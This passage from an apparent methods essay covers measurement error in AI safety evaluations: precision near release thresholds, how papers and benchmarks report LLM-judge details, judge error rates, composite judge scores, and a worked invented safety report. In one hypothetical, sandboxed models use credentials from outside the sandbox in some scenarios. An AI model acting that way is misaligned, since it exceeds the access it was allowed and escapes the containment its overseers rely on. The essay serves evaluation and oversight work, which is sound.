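A developer deciding whether to release a model needs precise estimates near the limit for release. Suppose the developer requires a trait level of at least 2, and the new model's estimate is 2.3. With the 100 items of difficulty 0, the standard error at level 2 is 0.31, so the estimate is only about one standard error above the limit. With 100 items of difficulty 2, the standard error would be 0.13, putting the estimate more than two standard errors above the limit. An overall reliability coefficient doesn't show this difference in precision at the limit, and neither does the dependability index Φ(λ), which averages over everything the evaluator scored.

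An evaluator who sets a limit on the harmful-response rate can calculate how often an evaluation design would pass models with different true harmful-response rates. Suppose the limit is 1%, and a model exactly at the limit should pass no more than 5% of the time. The table assumes independent prompts and a perfect judge.

| Prompts | Harmful responses allowed | Chance of passing, true rate 0.5% | Chance of passing, true rate 0.1% |
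|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0 | 13% | 67% |
| 2,000 | 12 | 79% | Over 99% |

With 400 prompts, the test would reject a third of models whose true rate is a tenth of the limit. Readers would not learn this from a report that gives only the upper bound after a model passes.

School testing already has a model for reporting precision at different levels. Smarter Balanced's *Reliability, Precision, and Errors of Measurement*, a technical report on American school tests, gives standard errors that vary with achievement level and shows how accurately the tests sort students into performance categories.

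A recent assessment of Anthropic shows how much precision can matter at a threshold. The company's safety policy sets a threshold for capabilities progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, provided the increase is plausibly due to AI (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). METR had access to internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated progress at about twice the earlier rate, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 (reported in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Cotra concludes that Anthropic appears to have crossed the threshold, but the interval includes values well below it. The interval excludes rates close to the earlier one, so the estimate is precise enough to show acceleration but not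 to show which side of the threshold Anthropic is on.

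## What evaluation reports disclose and what they should state

Readers can estimate the error in a harmful-response rate only if they know which judge the evaluator used, what instruction it was given, how many times it ran, and which responses people checked. If the report omits these facts, readers usually can't recover them from the rate.

### What papers and benchmarks disclose

Anand audited how often research papers give this information. The abstract describes an audit of 628 papers, but that is the number that five searches returned. Anand sampled 320 of them, a language model coded 312, and 227 compared AI systems by judge scores. The results below refer to those 227. (The table's caption in Anand's paper gives 92, but the percentages fit only 227.)

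| Information in the paper | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Name of the judge | 91.2% |
| Number of items | 70.0% |
| Any interval, standard deviation or significance test | 45.8% |
| Exact version of the judge | 38.8% |
| Whether the evaluation was repeated | 19.8% |
| Control of the order in which the judge saw the responses | 15.9% |

Sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of roughly 15% to 25% for the share of papers that repeated a call. That share is probably too high, because it includes papers that repeated a call only to swap the order of two responses. A person also coded 30 of the papers without seeing the model's answers, and disagreed with the model about repetition in only one. They agreed less on whether a paper gave the judge's exact version, which the person found in 73% of the papers and the model in 53%. Anand's abstract gives the share of papers reporting any uncertainty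 as 46% to 67%, and the upper figure would match 20 of the 30 hand-coded papers.

Anand also suggests that better-documented results are more reliable. In papers that named the judge and the number of items, 14 of 35 claimed improvements exceeded the smallest difference detectable on MT-Bench, compared with 6 of 25 in the other papers. The gap is 16 percentage points, but its 95% interval runs from about −7 to +39, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

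Messing surveyed ten benchmarks and three studies that used language models to label text. Four of the benchmarks (AlpacaEval, HELM, Chatbot Arena and Arena-Hard) publish intervals that reflect uncertainty from the choice of items or votes. None of the thirteen accounts for the wording of the judge's prompt in its reported uncertainty. MT-Bench relies on a single judge and publishes no interval. Its code does not fix the judge's version, so the same test can use a different version of the judge a few months later.

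AILuminate, the one safety benchmark in the survey, has 12,000 private prompts and a fixed group of evaluator models. According to Messing, its technical paper explains how to calculate upper and lower bounds for a score from the evaluators' error rates in each direction, which no other benchmark in the survey does. The public leaderboard shows only a grade from "Poor" to "Excellent". The technical paper also attributes considerable variance to the choice of prompts and to evaluator noise, but does not separate the two. Messing's tables are inconsistent on whether AILuminate covers the choice of items. Messing lists an affiliation with MLCommons, the organisation behind the benchmark.

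Messing also describes *Expanding the AI evaluation toolbox with statistical models* (2026), guidance from the US standards agency NIST. The guidance models benchmark results with two components, variation between questions and variation between answers to the same question. Neither component would show that a judge is strict with every response, so an evaluator who uses a judge would need to add a term for that strictness.

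Anand's audit covers research papers, and Messing's survey covers benchmarks and labelling studies. Neither shows how often AI developers or government institutes disclose these details in their safety reports.

### A gap of 0.2 percentage points

Reports should give the number of trials because a small gap between two low rates is very hard to detect. Suppose a developer tests three models in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to contain them. The newest model uses credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, the previous model in 3.3%, and a much older one in 39%.

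Assume that the true rates for the two newer models are exactly 3.1% and 3.3%. To detect that gap 80% of the time at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs this many independent trials per model:

n = 2.80² × (0.031 × 0.969 + 0.033 × 0.967) / 0.002² ≈ 120,000

The table shows the 95% interval around an observed gap of 0.2 points for different numbers of trials. Positive values mean the previous model has the higher rate.

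| Independent trials per model | Interval for the gap (points) |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | −1.3 to +1.7 |
| 10,000 | −0.3 to +0.7 |
| 120,000 | +0.1 to +0.3 |

If both models faced the same scenarios and their results had a correlation of 0.5, about 60,000 trials would be enough. Running 100 scenarios 1,200 times each would not give 120,000 independent trials, because the result would still depend heavily on those 100 scenarios. By contrast, fewer than 20 independent trials per model would usually reveal the gap between 3.1% and 39%.

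The scoring method also matters. A program that checks the system's logs for outside credentials may make very few mistakes. If a judge read the transcripts instead, a 0.2-percentage-point difference in its false-alarm rate between the two models could produce the whole gap, however many trials were run. With a specificity of about 99%, detecting such a difference 80% of the time would take about 39,000 harmless transcripts with gold labels per model. A report that gave the number of scenarios, the scoring method and an interval for the gap would let readers see whether the two newer models differ.

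### What the reporting proposals require

Several researchers have proposed what a report on a judge should contain. Zhu, whose experiment showed that a reliability coefficient can describe the scored answers better than the judge, recommends four reporting lines:

- the number of checklist elements, responses and question groups, with the spread of the gold totals and the average correlation between elements, wherever a reliability coefficient appears
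- each coefficient next to its value on gold labels
- the index Φ(λ) under its proper name, a dependability coefficient, without comparing it to an accuracy
- the judge's error rates in each direction, overall and for each line of the checklist, with intervals that allow for related questions

Only the last of these describes the judge directly, and it can also show what to fix. In Zhu's data, 5 of 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors, so it would make sense to rewrite those five first.

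Fiedler asks evaluators to report Youden's J (sensitivity + specificity − 1) for each tested model and the difference in J between models, with intervals for both. Evaluators would then have had a warning in the biology comparison, where shared calibration gave the wrong result. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.29 lower for one model than for the other (interval 0.13 to 0.46).

J can hide differences in the judge's false positive rate, which matters most when harms are rare. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97% on model A's responses, and 88% and 99% on model B's. J is 0.87 for both. If B's true harmful-response rate is 2%, the judge will flag about 2.7% of its responses, and correcting that figure with A's error rates gives −0.3%. Zhu's separate error rates would show the problem, so a safety report should give sensitivity and specificity for each model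 even if it also gives J.

Messing's checklist has three tiers. The minimum is the exact instruction, the judge's name, version, provider and date, the temperature, the number of repetitions and the method of extracting the score. The middle tier adds a test of different wordings and details of the serving software. The top tier adds variance components and a predicted error for the chosen design. The checklist omits the judge's errors against gold labels. It also omits the number of judges, although disagreement between judges was the largest source of variance in Messing's safety data.

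*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami et al., 2026) proposes a datasheet for judges. Zhu cites the paper as a sign that psychometric methods are reaching this field, but notes that it does not mention internal consistency or Cronbach's alpha.

Educational testers already have a common reference for reporting measurement error. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), published by three American professional associations, calls for reporting the standard error of measurement in the same units as the score. If a test has a cut-off, testers should also report the standard error near it and estimate how many people would get the same classification if tested again. If scoring involves judgment, they should report how consistently raters score.

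Zhu's proposal comes closest to meeting the requirement about cut-offs, because its example wording includes the judge's accuracy at the pass mark. But that accuracy measures something different from the *Standards*' consistency figure, because a judge can give the same wrong verdict every time.

### A single score for a judge

The Judge Card, from *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, is a form that records the judge's version, the audit date, the safety policy, the output format and the number of unreadable verdicts. It also gives the results of the rewording tests and combines them into a Policy Invariance Score:

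score = 1 − S × (0.4 × excess flip rate + 0.3 × share of policy-switch flips in the wrong direction + 0.3 × share of flips that are "unreasonable")

The score can't fall below zero. Weng and colleagues say that the three weights reflect their own view of how serious each failure is. They set the scale S to 5 so that the worst result they observed would score about 0.03. They report that judges' scores differ by more than a factor of 20, from 0.70 to 0.03, but this ratio depends on S. With S = 2, the same two results would score 0.88 and 0.61.

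The next table shows the score recalculated from the published components. The last column keeps S at 5 but moves the weight on unreasonable flips to the excess flip rate.

| Judge | Published score | With S = 2 | No weight on unreasonable flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.54 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.88 |

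A score of 0.8 or more counts as "robust" and one below 0.4 as "unreliable". Changing S does not reorder the judges, but it moves DeepSeek-V3.2 from "unreliable" to "moderate". Changing the weights puts GPT-5.6-sol first. In the published score, it loses points only for unreasonable flips, a measure that includes ordinary rerun noise.

The scores also vary between audits. When Weng and colleagues later repeated the test with the same number of reruns, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.48, up from 0.28. Under a second safety policy it scored 0.66, the highest among the judges tested with it. The provider may have changed the model between the two audits, which is one reason the card includes a date. These results support their advice to fill in a new card for each policy. They also suggest that evaluators should publish the separate measurements and leave out the combined score.

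### More reruns or more judges

Ayyagari, who found that judges change some verdicts even at temperature zero, recommends using at least two judges from different families and running each at least five times. Five runs give only a rough estimate of how often a judge would flag any one response. If a judge never flags a response in five runs, the 95% interval for its chance of flagging that response extends to about 43%. After ten runs without a flag, the interval extends to 28%.

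In Anand's calculations for comparing models on MT-Bench, the best designs used a single run, because extra runs reduce only the rerun noise. With a budget of 120 judge calls per model, the best design was 30 items and four judges. With 1,080 calls, it was 108 items and ten judges.

In Ayyagari's own results, 12 of 15 expected rankings between pairs of models held in all ten runs of the main judge, but only 8 held in every run of every judge that assessed them. Part of that drop is inevitable because each added judge gives a ranking another chance to fail. Even when each judge's most common result across its runs is used, only 10 of the 15 held for every judge.

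An evaluator who wants a precise average should spend the budget on more items and judges. One who plans to act on individual verdicts, for example by sending flagged responses to a reviewer, needs to know how often those verdicts change between runs. Rerunning the judge on a subset of responses can show this. Four more runs on 80 of 400 responses take 320 extra calls, compared with 1,600 for all 400.

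The proposals differ most in how much human work they require. The table applies them to a test with 400 responses from one model.

| Proposal | Judge calls | Human work | Main error left unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu's four lines | 400 | Gold labels for a subset | Differences between wordings |
| Youden's J for each model | 400 | Gold labels for every tested model | Differences between wordings |
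| Messing's pilot with one judge | 850 | None | Differences between judges |
| Three judges, one run each | 1,200 | None | Errors that the judges share |
| Judge Card | At least 3,200 | Checking rewritten policies, labelling clear and ambiguous cases | Errors against gold labels |
| Five runs of two judges | 4,000 | None | Errors that the judges share |

Messing's pilot adds 450 calls (30 items, each run five times with each of three wordings). The Judge Card requires eight calls per response, not counting the additional test that switches between strict and lenient policies.

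Ayyagari also recommends publishing the full table of scores from every run. This takes almost no effort and lets readers calculate whichever error they need. A safety evaluator could publish verdicts under item numbers without releasing the harmful text.

The report should also state how many judges and instructions the evaluator tried before choosing one. Messing simulated a developer who tries ten configurations and publishes only the best result. With variance components from the safety data, picking the best result improved the score by 6 percentage points on average. The harmful-response rate in those data was about 6%, so an improvement of that size could hide most of the harm. Evaluators can prevent this by choosing the configuration on separate responses before scoring the test.

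### A worked report

The following report describes an invented safety test. The developer will release its model only if the test gives good evidence that the model's harmful-response rate is below 4%.

| Part of the report | What it states |
|---|---|
| Quantity measured | The share of responses that at least two of three trained annotators would call harmful, for single English requests of the kinds sampled, with the default system prompt at temperature 1 |
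| Items | 1,000 requests in three versions each, with one response to each of the 3,000 prompts, and counts for each category of harm |
| Judge | Name, dated version, provider, temperature, cut-off and full instruction; chosen from four instructions on separate responses; no unreadable verdicts |
| Judged rate | 141 of 3,000 responses flagged (4.7%) |
| Human labels | All 141 flagged responses, of which 54 were harmful, and a random 600 of the other 2,859, of which one was harmful |
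| Corrected rate | 2.0%, with a 95% interval from 1.4% to 3.0% |
| Judge's errors | Specificity 97.0%; sensitivity about 92%, but possibly as low as 67% |
| Other wordings | Judged rates of 3.9% and 5.8% with the same judge |
| Other judges | Judged rates of 3.1% and 7.0% with the same instruction |
| Reruns | 12 of 600 verdicts changed (2%), with caching disabled |
| Effect of the labelling rule | 1.3% if all three annotators must agree, 3.2% if one is enough |
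| Not measured | Conversations with several turns, other languages, determined attackers, and harms outside the listed categories |

The corrected rate comes from a weighted count. Annotators found 54 harmful responses among those the judge flagged. They found one more in a sample of 600 of the 2,859 unflagged responses, which suggests about 4.8 (2,859/600) among all the unflagged ones. The estimated total is 58.8 out of 3,000, or 2.0%.

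The corrected rate has two sources of error:

| Source | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| Choice of prompts, and random variation in the tested model's responses | 0.34 |
| Unflagged responses that nobody read | 0.14 |
| Both together | 0.37 |

The first figure assumes a correlation of 0.4 between versions of the same request. If the versions were independent, the figure would be 0.25. The second figure is rough because it depends on a single harmful response. An exact interval for missed harm runs from almost zero to 0.9 percentage points of the total rate. Including this interval in the calculation extends the overall interval further above the estimate than below it.

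This breakdown omits the spread between judges, although the judged rates ranged from 3.1% to 7.0%. The human labels already correct for the main judge's strictness, so adding a term for strictness would count the same error twice. A different judge, corrected in the same way, should give a similar rate, though perhaps with a wider interval. The spread would belong in the error if the developer published the uncorrected 4.7% as an estimate of the rate any suitable judge would give. The standard deviation across the three judges is about 2 points, much larger than the sampling error.

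The corrected rate ranges from 1.3% to 3.2% depending on the labelling rule, about as wide a range as the 95% interval. The report gives these rates separately because the rule is part of what the developer is measuring. Averaging them would give a rate that matches none of the three definitions of harm.

For the release decision, the developer sets a pass mark before the test. At the limit, a true rate of 4%, the standard error would be about 0.52 points. A pass mark of 4 − 1.645 × 0.52, or about 3.1%, gives a model exactly at the limit a 5% chance of passing. A model with a true rate of 3% would pass about 60% of the time, and one with a true rate of 2% would almost always pass. The tested model passes with a corrected rate of 2.0%. A corrected rate of 3.0% would also have passed, but the report would have shown that the result was close.

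A comparison with the previous model needs its own error estimate. If annotators label that model's responses in the same way, and the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5, the test would detect a true gap of 1.1 percentage points 80% of the time. The developer could not use it to show an improvement from 2.0% to 1.7%.

Messing recommends checking the test's prompts against an established list of hazards and reporting the gaps. These gaps belong under "not measured", because no standard error reflects types of harm the test leaves out.

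The full design takes 15,600 judge calls, made up of five sets of 3,000 verdicts plus 600 reruns. Messing paid about $12 for 50,760 calls that returned only a short verdict, so at that price these would cost less than $4. The total could be far higher with a more expensive judge that explains its reasoning. Human work is the larger expense. If three annotators each read 741 responses at two minutes per response, they will spend about 74 hours in total.

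### A version for a small budget

An evaluator with 400 prompts and a few hours of human time can still report a useful result. Suppose the judge flags 19 responses. One person reads those 19 and a random 100 of the others, which takes about four hours at two minutes each. That person finds eight harmful responses among the 19 and none among the 100.

The report can then state that 2.0% of responses were both flagged and confirmed as harmful, with a 95% interval from 0.9% to 3.9%. It should add that the judge may have missed harmful responses making up as much as 3.5% of all responses. These results are too imprecise to show that the model's rate of harmful responses is below 4%, but they show that more than half of the judge's flags were false alarms.

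Running a second judge and a second wording on all 400 responses adds 800 calls. Two values are too few to estimate a standard deviation well, but they can reveal a serious problem, such as a rate that doubles when the instruction changes. The rest of the minimum report requires no further calls: the exact instruction, the judge's version and date, the cut-off, the number of prompts and related versions, the number of unreadable verdicts, and how many configurations the evaluator tried.

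Reading all 400 responses would take one person about 13 hours. For a test this small, that may be the best use of the budget, because it removes the uncertainty about what the judge missed. An evaluator who can't get any human labels should report the result as the share of responses that a named judge flagged under a given instruction, not as the model's harmful-response rate.
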